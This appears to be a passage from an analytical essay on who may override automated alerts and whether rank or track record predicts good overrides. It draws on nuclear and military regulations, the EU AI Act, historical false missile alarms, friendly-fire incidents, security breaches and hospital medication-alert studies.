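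One override therefore falls under two policies. Somebody inside the plant has to agree to it first, and the regulator hears about it afterwards. Prior approval takes only seconds, even in an emergency, because the same regulation requires a senior operator to be in the control room whenever a reactor is running. This reviewer is a few steps away and looking at the same instruments, which also makes the review less independent than one by somebody elsewhere.

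However, the licensed operator does not always make the final decision. In 2004 the NRC's staff approved an industry template under which even a plant's highest-ranking official needed a senior operator's approval to depart from the plant's licence. Some people in the industry questioned whether this contradicted the NRC's earlier position. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft for public comment, explained that the rule does not require such approval. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them "as higher authorities in the chain of command", and they need neither an operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. The commission had said much the same when it made the rule in 1983. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* lists the clarification as issued on October 29, 2008.

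Of all the texts discussed here, this is the clearest case of rank prevailing over tested skill. A senior operator has passed a written examination and an operating test, and has to keep requalifying. In support of the NRC's reading, the official in charge of an emergency may know about an evacuation, or about damage elsewhere on the site, that operators cannot see from the control room. But that is a reason to give the official a say, and it does not explain why the operator should lose hers. The NRC does let plants require both to agree, and it concedes that this seems more stringent. Because either person could refuse, this requirement would block more bad departures and also more good ones.

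A newer set of nuclear rules, Part 53, keeps the emergency power and the prior approval. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a "generally licensed" operator can give the approval at plants whose design depends less on human action to control an accident. Part 53 also lets a plant adjust its output to demand if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately refuse demands that would threaten safe operation. The regulator apparently regards a person and a machine as interchangeable for this kind of refusal.

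### When silence counts as consent

US Navy doctrine deals with urgency through *command by negation*. The officer in command of a naval force delegates a task such as air defence to a subordinate commander, who acts without asking permission and keeps the superior informed. The subordinate's action stands unless the superior vetoes it.

This resembles the arrangement in Aghion and Tirole's model in which the subordinate acts at once and the superior can reverse him later. But nobody can undo a missile strike, so the superior's veto is useful only before the launch or while the crew can still abort the missile. In effect, she reviews the attack beforehand, in whatever time events allow. Her silence may mean that she agrees, that she is busy or that the message never reached her. The attack goes ahead in each case, as one did in 2024 when nobody vetoed a Navy ship's mistaken attack on American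 aircraft.

A person who supervises an autonomous weapon is in much the same position as that superior, because the machine acts unless she stops it. The main US policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a system's functions on and off. If a system cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive does not require an operator to give reasons before stopping a weapon.

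The Department of Defense requires reasons much earlier, and from different people. When it reissued the directive, it said senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon falls under specific exemptions. Whoever wants to field the weapon must therefore explain why. These reviews do little to help an operator decide whether a particular engagement is a mistake.

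A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. But an operator with two seconds to object can be fully responsible for an engagement she had almost no chance to judge. ARI, a US advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that such supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. It asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defences against fast attacks. Five seconds would give the operator time to veto an engagement, but whether she could make an informed decision would depend on what she can see in that time.

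These provisions may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a revision could curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him describing the existing safeguards, including that weapons "allow for termination". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, before the 90 days ended on September 3.

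### Who may turn an alarm off

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has come closest to regulating dismissals directly. Its safety goal on clinical alarms required each hospital to write policies specifying who may set, change or switch off an alarm's limits, and when staff may disable an alarm signal. The wording described here comes from the commission's National Patient Safety Goals, which it replaced with National Performance Goals in January 2026.

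These permissions mostly cover changes to an alarm's settings, not responses to a single alarm that has sounded. A nurse who lowers the limit on an oxygen alarm from 90% to 85% is like the analyst who writes an exception into a detection rule. It makes sense to require a named authority for this and to be less strict about a nurse who silences one alarm at the bedside.

The commission let each hospital decide who should have that authority. A hospital could restrict changes to physicians, allow any nurse to make them, or allow only nurses who had passed a test. It could also choose whether to require a written reason. We can infer from the goal that the commission wanted hospitals to decide deliberately, but not which policy it preferred.

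### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can override an output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. It does not require overseers to give reasons before or after they intervene, and it does not specify who may overrule them. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but the Act does not define a test of competence.

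Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either of them can therefore block action. The earlier table includes this arrangement, where either reviewer can dismiss an alert. It left very few false alerts open but missed nearly twice as many real ones as a single reviewer did.

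That choice is defensible for a face match, because the person harmed by a false match is usually an innocent passer-by. The drafters were evidently willing to lose some true matches to protect such people. They also wrote "separately", which addresses the problem of a second reviewer who accepts the first one's word. But the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because those are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

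These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists individually, such as biometric identification. Even if the duties are postponed, the article is still evidence of what the people who wrote it intended.

### Posts, licences and records

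| Rule | Who holds the right | What it covers | When reasons are due | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 91.3 | Pilot in command | Departing from flight rules in an emergency | Afterwards, on request | Nobody named |
| 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Licensed senior operator, or a superior | Departing from the plant's licence in an emergency | Approval before, report after | Higher authorities at the plant |
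| Command by negation | Subordinate commander | Any delegated action | Keeps the superior informed | Superior, by veto |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and trained operators | Stopping a weapon | Not specified | Not specified |
| Joint Commission alarm goal | Whomever the hospital names | Changing or switching off alarms | Hospital decides | Hospital decides |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned by the deploying organization | Disregarding or reversing outputs, and stops | Not specified | Not specified |

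Each of these rights belongs to a post or to someone an organization has appointed. Several also require some skill. Pilots and reactor operators have to pass tests, the directive refers to trained operators, and the AI Act requires competence. But everyone who passes a test gets the same right, which doesn't grow or shrink with the results of their own overrides, and none of the texts mentions a track record.

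There are decent reasons for this. A rule has to identify somebody at once, even when the best person is on holiday. Emergencies in cockpits and control rooms are also so rare that no individual could build a meaningful record of handling them, so the rule of three applies here too. The second reason is weaker in hospitals, where alarms are constant. A hospital could have let nurses change more settings as their records improved, and nothing in the Joint Commission's list would have prevented it.

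The texts tend to make stopping easier than carrying on. Neither the directive nor Article 14 requires anyone to justify a stop in advance. The nuclear rules are stricter about resuming than about halting. Plants covered by certain earthquake criteria must shut down after a strong enough earthquake, and the eCFR text requires them to show the NRC that nothing essential is damaged before they restart. If a plant's specifications require a shutdown that would bring no safety benefit, the emergency clause does not apply, and to keep running the plant needs the NRC to agree not to enforce the specification.

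A general rule that dismissals need more justification than stops is harder to find. Article 14 lets an overseer disregard an output as freely as press the stop button. This is reasonable when the output is a decision against somebody, such as a refused loan, because disregarding it usually spares that person. It is less clearly reasonable when the output is a warning that a patient is deteriorating, but the article doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Some US child welfare agencies do treat warnings differently, requiring a supervisor's approval before a call screener can dismiss a high risk score.

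### Authority on paper

A regulation does not enforce itself, unlike the software permissions that some companies use to limit AI agents. A right to override can exist for years without anyone using it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), is largely about this gap between having the right and using it. The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, goes through a dozen assumptions that it considers wrong or misleading. Two of them are that a system will hand over control when it reaches a situation it cannot handle, and that operators will then know what to do.

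The most relevant assumption here is that operators have the authority to decide. The EDPS argues that people with a formal right to override may still not use it, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right or feel unqualified to challenge it. The fear is rational if an employee who overrides a correct recommendation is blamed for a visible personal error, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the system. Even an employee who thinks the system is probably wrong may then go along with it.

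The paper's most telling example is Poland's employment service, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019 to determine how much help they received. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. In some places, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers kept their formal authority but lost it in practice. The managers, one level up, seem to have had the same fear as the operators the EDPS describes.

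In other cases people never had the authority to override the system, or had it but pursued other goals. The external advisory group for the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020 had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Australian officials could have rejected the debt notices that the Robodebt system produced for welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many officials processed them without a proper review. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness when deciding whether to follow an AI system's recommendation.

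The EDPS chose these examples to illustrate its argument, so they do not establish how common the problem is. They do show that a rule can settle little by itself. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, enough information, the agency to use both, and intentions that fit the role. Legislators can require a stop button and a readable display, and they can require an organization to grant authority, as Article 26 does. It is much harder to legislate against a manager showing disapproval of overrides. In Poland, an adviser whose manager had banned overrides would have produced the same decisions as one who had never had the right to override.

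## Investigations of false alarms, friendly fire and missed intrusions

A rule can give someone the right to override a system, but it does not determine whether the person will use that right or whether anyone will listen. Accident investigations provide better evidence of both, because investigators can often reconstruct minute by minute what a system signalled, who doubted it and what that person told a superior. They usually learn much less about why the superior did or did not believe that person.

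### Three levels of conference call

In 1979 and 1980 the United States watched for missile attacks from four command posts. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, had one in Nebraska, and the Pentagon had a command center of its own and an alternate in Maryland. Some satellites and radars sent their data to all four posts. The others reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference call. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, describe three levels of call:

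| Conference | Who joins | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | 3,850 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

Only 147 of the display conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. NORAD's commander ended a display conference by judging whether there was a threat, so nearly all alarms were dismissed at the lowest level and the president never heard of them.

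NORAD also told the other posts how sure it was. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes "confidence assessments" that NORAD sent with its warnings. By 1985, operators of one type of radar were adding their own confidence in each report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). This is a sensible way to preserve doubt as a judgment moves up a chain, provided everyone knows what the confidence refers to.

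William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, joined a call at four in the morning on October 3, 1979. A West Coast radar had indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalls hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. The radar had in fact picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. NORAD seems to have meant that it trusted its equipment, but a frightened listener could easily have thought it meant the attack was real.

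Odom writes that the Pentagon's duty officer should "technically" have started a higher-level call at that point, which would have brought in the secretary of defense. The officer considered it but decided against it, setting aside both a high-confidence warning and a procedure, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom records these reasons without complaint and does not mention anyone asking for them beforehand.

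### When everyone agreed that the alarm was false

On November 9, 1979, a test scenario of a mass attack got into NORAD's live computer system and appeared on screens there and at other posts. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the response. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that data coming to them directly from the sensors did not match the warning. At about the same time, NORAD's staff began to notice that their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles while their radars showed none. The conference ruled the warning spurious in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment.

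NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that its officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off anyway, though the president was not on board.

On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip in a NORAD communications device put random 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents that partly conflict. At 2:25 a.m., SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's senior controller still ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

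He was following a rule, so his order does not necessarily mean he doubted NORAD. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told President Carter that the bombers had to go on higher alert after any warning, however unlikely it might later look, because a real attack could otherwise destroy them on the ground. Starting the engines was a minor precaution, and the crews could switch them off again.

The events after NORAD declared all clear at 2:28 are harder to explain. New false missiles appeared on the displays at SAC and the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's duty officer convened a display conference at 2:39. NORAD assessed the information as false a minute later. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. But at 2:49 the duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.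 NORAD issued a formal "no" at 2:54, and the conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false display.

Hart and Goldwater say the officer convened the higher conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everybody knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this far too generous, since NORAD had already given the same answer several times. Both could be partly right. If nothing in the procedures made NORAD's informal "no" final, a duty officer who believed it might still have wanted somebody senior to repeat it. In that case, the officer escalated to get the dismissal accepted, and doing so launched an aircraft that would otherwise have stayed on the ground.

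NORAD also could not easily explain what the others were seeing, because its own screens received data by a different route and never showed the false missiles. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that the people best qualified to analyse the discrepancy could not see the data they were sending out, and that this delayed the resolution. NORAD could truthfully report that its sensors had detected nothing, but it could not tell an officer at SAC why the display there showed 200 missiles, which is probably what the officer most wanted to know.

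### "No confidence" on June 6

The fault came back three days later, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and its crews started their engines again. The Pentagon convened a display conference within two minutes. This time, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD "immediately assessed no confidence in the displays", and no further alert actions followed. The conference ended about four minutes after the first false reading. GAO lists the incident as a threat assessment conference, but according to Odom's memo of the same day, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), it was contained below that level. Hart and Goldwater also list it below that level.

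"No confidence in the displays" is a much better message than "high confidence in the system", because it makes clear what the confidence is about. It is also close to an unexplained override, since the other posts accepted it without a long discussion. But the wording may have had little to do with the quick result, because everyone had seen the same error three days before. The command posts had also opened a permanent voice line, which a fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980) describes as a way to override false computer indications. Under its own rule, SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

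The documents identify the officers almost entirely by position, and none mentions how often a particular NORAD director had been right before. The other command posts therefore seem to have trusted NORAD because of its role and its access to the sensors. Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert. Carter had probably never met the officers involved, so he was being asked for referral trust, meaning trust based on Brown's opinion of them.

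SAC gave NORAD's judgment more weight afterwards. SAC's duty officer had been under instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from that July, SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or SAC had data directly from the sensors. This is a rare case of an organization giving more weight to another party's judgment after that party had been right, although the added weight went to NORAD as a body and not to any officer.

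Later procedures keep some of this caution, but not always. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes US rules from 2011 that require an operator in a regional warning unit to take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This speeds up reporting when time is shortest, but it removes a check just as people are most likely to believe a false report.

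### What Petrov told his superiors

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signalled the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. The designers had tried to prevent false alarms. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites viewed the American missile fields from an angle at which a rising missile would stand out against black space and clouds were less likely to cause errors. Sunlight reflected from clouds seems to have triggered the warnings anyway.

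The officer on duty was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. In some accounts he keeps the warning from his superiors, and in others he reports it to them as false. One of his earliest interviews, with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in February 1999, supports the second version. Petrov said the reports came so fast that an alert went to the general staff automatically before he could judge whether it was genuine, so he could not have withheld it. Within about five minutes he decided the warning was false and told his superiors so.

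Petrov gave Hoffman reasons that would have persuaded most people. An American attack would have been massive, but the warning showed only five missiles. Ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to see much. He also said the decision was partly a guess and described a gut feeling. Nobody seems to have demanded his reasons before accepting his report. Investigators later asked why he had not filled in his log, and he said he had had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

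It is well established that the alarm was false, that Petrov judged it to be false, and that no retaliation followed. But most details of his reasoning come from what he recalled more than fifteen years later. We don't know how much his superiors relied on his judgment rather than on the radars, which showed no missiles, or what they would have done if he had reported the attack as real. The claim that he personally prevented a nuclear war depends on that last question.

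### Patriot crews and the veto they held

Unlike Petrov, who gave his superiors his opinion, the crew of a US Patriot missile battery consulted nobody higher up before shooting down a British Tornado on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. Both men aboard died. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew checked for an electronic identification signal, got no reply and fired in self-defence. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to the battalion headquarters, which might have had a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry also criticized training that had prepared crews to recognize threats but not false alarms.

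On April 2 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that crews had kept their launchers on standby since the Tornado shootdown. Unlike the Tornado crew, this battery had a battalion headquarters available. An officer there saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered the launchers to be made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and only standby had been keeping it from firing, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

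John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews could not effectively use the veto they formally held. The Army had treated automation as a reason to demand less expertise from crews, and it trained them largely through routine drills. Crews then had to watch a mostly reliable system for long periods and catch its rare mistakes within seconds, which people do badly even when they try hard. On this view, giving the same crews more authority would have changed very little.

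The operators also had to pick out enemy missiles from a much larger number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated in 2005 that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board also noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

### Five minutes without a veto

Kahn and colleagues found that the US Navy's practice with its AEGIS system leans towards human judgment, but a similar accident still happened on December 22, 2024. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, an AEGIS ship, was in the Red Sea defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against Houthi drones and missiles. Its crew mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for incoming missiles and shot one down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped.

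The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the ship's systems for identifying friendly aircraft had faults, and that people who knew about the faults had not reported them up the chain of command. Because the captain had not been told, he trusted the identifications more than they deserved and had no particular reason to question them.

The investigators also found that the captain's team had challenged him only weakly. The Navy expects "forceful backup" from subordinates, meaning that they speak up when they think a superior is making a mistake, and repeat themselves if necessary. A hesitant objection is easy to miss in a noisy control room. The captain may also take it as a sign that the objector isn't sure, and then he has to decide how much weight to give that particular person's doubt.

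The last check was outside the ship. Under command by negation, the cruiser could engage unless the strike group's command vetoed it. The battle watch captain, who stands watch on the group commander's behalf, did not veto the engagement for almost five minutes, nearly sixty times the five seconds that ARI proposed for autonomous weapons. Evidently, extra time doesn't lead to a veto if the person who can issue it has no clear sign that anything is wrong, or assumes that the people closer to the radar know better. Investigators also blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, so the watch captain may have had little basis for judging how far to trust the ship's crew.

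### Correct alerts that people set aside

In the military cases the danger was that people would believe a false warning, but the warnings in the security breach at Target, an American retailer, were true. According to a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation from March 2014, a new detection tool flagged malicious software on Target's network on November 30, 2013. A monitoring team in Bangalore saw the alerts and notified the company's security operations centre in Minneapolis, which did not follow up effectively then or when more alerts arrived on December 2. Target began to investigate in earnest only after the Justice Department contacted it on December 12. By then the intruders had taken about 40 million payment card numbers.

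The junior team in Bangalore correctly escalated the alert, but the Minneapolis team above it dismissed it. Either team could dismiss an alert alone. A Target spokeswoman later said that the team had evaluated the activity and determined that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. She didn't explain why, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone had asked for a reason at the time. We also don't know what the Minneapolis team thought of its colleagues in Bangalore. If they had forwarded hundreds of harmless alerts that month, ignoring one more might have seemed reasonable. The alerts also had a generic label, which probably made them easier to dismiss.

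The tool could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had switched this function off, so the outcome depended entirely on the people reading the alerts. Security teams often switch off automatic deletion in a new product because it can break something important.

In March 2023, 3CX, which sells business telephone software, took security alerts about its own desktop application for false positives. Customers had found that their security tools were flagging the application as malicious, and some asked on the company's forum whether this was a false alarm. The chief executive, Nick Galea, later said that 3CX had checked the application on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, and that none had flagged it. About a week after the first reports, the security company CrowdStrike announced that the application was compromised.

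Dozens of antivirus programs can all miss the same new malicious code, because many of them work by recognizing code that somebody has already catalogued. This is Sagan's common-mode error, and it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among dozens of independent reviewers. The tools that raised the alarm had better evidence because they monitored what the application did while it was running.

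If customers made a mistake, it was trusting 3CX to judge the alert because it made good telephone software. 3CX knew the application better than anyone, but it had no special knowledge of whether someone had broken into its systems, and it had some reason to hope that nobody had. Investigators from the security company Mandiant traced the break-in to another firm's compromised trading software, which a 3CX employee had installed, so 3CX's customers had been relying on that firm without knowing it.

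### Dismissals that leave no file

Nearly all of these cases are famous because somebody was killed, robbed or badly frightened. Correct dismissals are far more common, but hardly anyone records them. On May 28, 1980, six days before the first June alert, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the display in Maryland showed 9,000. The officers correctly took no alert action. The public first learned of this in 2012, and might never have learned of it if the same fault had not caused so much trouble the following week. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment might send out false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such events before that June.

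Surviving memos record a few successes. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a conference that ended after seven minutes when NORAD found a computer mistake. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes another that lasted five minutes, until Soviet test missiles landed in Kamchatka. Odom thought the officers might have avoided calling the second conference but had been prudent to call it.

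This makes it risky to draw general lessons from the famous cases. Analyst A, in the earlier example, dismissed 941 alerts, was wrong about one, and was never asked for reasons for any of them. If the wrong dismissal led to a breach, investigators might discover that nobody had questioned it and could easily conclude that this was the cause. To learn whether asking helps, one would have to compare questioned dismissals with similar unquestioned ones, including those that turned out well. A single case can still disprove a general claim. June 3 shows that an alarm can continue for half an hour after everyone has accepted that it is false.

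Investigators also know the outcome, which affects their judgment even when they try to ignore it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been harmed, in two versions that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. The same bias probably affects investigations of dismissed alerts that preceded disasters, as well as tributes to officers who turned out to be right.

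Looking for someone to blame can also distort the facts. UPI (2019) blames the November 1979 false alarm on a lieutenant colonel who put a war games tape into the wrong machine. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

Sources disagree about the date of the best-known story. Odom is supposed to have woken the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report first 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. He reportedly called again with the all clear a minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president. The National Security Archive dates this to November 9, 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 3, 1980. The June date seems more likely, because the false displays that night appeared shortly before three and included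 2,020 missiles of one type and 200 of another.

Good outcomes also make it hard to judge how well the warning system worked. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people in the system had correctly evaluated the false information in June 1980. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, Sagan objects that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater also worried about missing a real attack. They asked whether the controllers who recognized the false data so quickly could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data, but they did not find an answer.

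## Override records from hospitals, courts and child welfare

Accident investigations begin with something that went wrong, so they provide little information about overrides that turned out well. Hospitals, courts and child welfare agencies keep computer records of thousands of routine overrides, good and bad. Researchers can use these records to check whether people with more rank or experience make better overrides, and where they have checked, the answer is mostly no. The evidence is thin for hospitals and considerably stronger for judges who decide on bail.

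### How often and how well

Most of the hospital records concern medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination with another drug, or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. The software logs each response, so anyone with access to the log can count how often a doctor overrides alerts. Finding out how often the doctor was right to override takes much more work, because somebody has to read the patients' charts.

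Counting overrides is a poor substitute for reviewing them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 kidney-related alerts. The 25 most frequent overriders overrode 95% of their alerts, compared with 79% for everyone else. Reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and judged only 29% to be appropriate. The share was only slightly higher among the less frequent overriders.

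A doctor's score also depends on which alerts she gets. Over three years at one 793-bed teaching hospital, staff overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug combinations and duplicate drugs. About 60% of overrides were appropriate across all the types of alert that reviewers examined there. The share was 98% for alerts about duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's age and 2% for those that did so because of the patient's kidneys.

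Suppose two doctors both match these averages exactly. One overrides 90 duplicate-drug alerts and 10 kidney alerts, and about 88% of her overrides are appropriate. The other overrides 50 of each, and only 50% of his are appropriate. A hospital that ranked its doctors by this percentage would trust her far more than him, although they would handle any given alert equally well. A surgeon and a kidney specialist probably override different mixes of alerts, and junior and senior doctors may too.

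Reviewers also disagree about what makes an override appropriate. They judged 2% of kidney alert overrides appropriate in the teaching hospital and 29% among the outpatients. Differences in patients or doctors may explain some of this gap. But the outpatient reviewers accepted many overrides because the patient's kidney function had only temporarily dipped below the limit for the drug, and a stricter reviewer might have rejected those.

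Even the reference books are open to dispute. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues, 2022) examined 11,350 serious alerts at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. In the most serious class of drug interactions, the most common alert was for taking clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, with certain drugs for stomach acid. Naeem and colleagues note that studies conflict on whether this combination harms patients, and they suggest downgrading the alert for some of the stomach drugs. A doctor's decision to override it could therefore reflect either carelessness or knowledge of the newer studies.

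The reviewers' verdicts are still useful. Naeem and colleagues cite a finding that inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm to the patient. One study of Boston clinics also showed that reviewers who share a set of criteria can apply them consistently. The main risk is in comparing percentages from studies that used different criteria. Comparing junior and senior staff within one study avoids that problem, but the two groups may still have received different alerts.

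### Senior and junior prescribers

Junior doctors often override a larger share of alerts than senior ones. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an academic hospital's emergency department. Residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, overrode 64% of their alerts. Fellows, who are further along in their training, overrode 61%, and senior faculty 56%. The difference between residents and faculty remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' condition and other factors, but override rates don't measure whether the doctor or the alert was right.

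Which group of doctors overrides more can depend on whether overrides are counted per prescription or per alert. *The Effect of Provider Characteristics on the Responses to Medication-Related Decision Support* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2015) studied 422 doctors at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. House staff (doctors still in training) made almost 80% more overrides per prescription than staff physicians, but they overrode a slightly smaller share of the alerts they received, 45% compared with 49%.

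Both results can be true if the prescriptions of house staff set off more alerts. Suppose a junior and a senior doctor each write 100 prescriptions. The junior gets 40 alerts and overrides 18 of them, while the senior gets 20 and overrides 10. The junior overrides more alerts but also accepts a larger share of them. Someone could therefore use the same records to argue that juniors ignore the computer or that seniors do, depending on whether they count overrides per prescription or per alert.

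Graduates of the five top-ranked medical schools also overrode more alerts per prescription. This surprised Cho and colleagues, who suggest that these doctors may be overconfident. But they did not check whether any of the overrides were appropriate, so the graduates may instead have been better at recognizing useless alerts.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked overrides of drug interaction alerts in the same group of practices. They took the 62 people with the highest override rates and reviewed eight overrides by each. A pharmacist and a physician first screened the overrides for dangerous combinations. For those that passed, the researchers checked the patient's chart to see whether the prescriber had done what they promised when overriding the alert, such as ordering a blood test, or whether the chart supported the reason given. The table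 leaves out six people whose role was unknown.

| Role | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate | Of those, borne out by the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff physicians (31) | 248 | 58% | 47% |
| Residents (7) | 56 | 70% | 54% |
| House officers and fellows (4) | 32 | 78% | 64% |
| Nurses (9) | 72 | 82% | 83% |
| Medical assistants (5) | 40 | 85% | 97% |

The most senior group did worst in both columns of percentages. Most roles included only a few people, and one person's overrides tend to resemble each other. After allowing for this, Slight and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce differences in appropriateness this large about 10% of the time. The differences in the last column were too large to attribute to chance. Nurses and medical assistants may also have handled simpler prescriptions than the physicians did.

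Age made no visible difference below 65. Prescribers under 35 and those between 35 and 65 both overrode appropriately 69% of the time. Women did much better than men, at 76% against 56%, a statistically significant difference. However, Slight and colleagues did not adjust for role, and in Cho's study of the same practices 54 of the 56 nurse practitioners were women. The difference between the sexes may therefore partly reflect a difference between professions, or the reverse.

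The study is a weak test of seniority because it includes only the people who overrode most. It left out any senior doctor with good judgment and an average override rate. Eight overrides are also too few to judge an individual, since someone whose overrides were wrong 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting all eight right. The study therefore does not show that senior doctors make worse overrides in general, but it also does not support letting staff physicians override without explanation.

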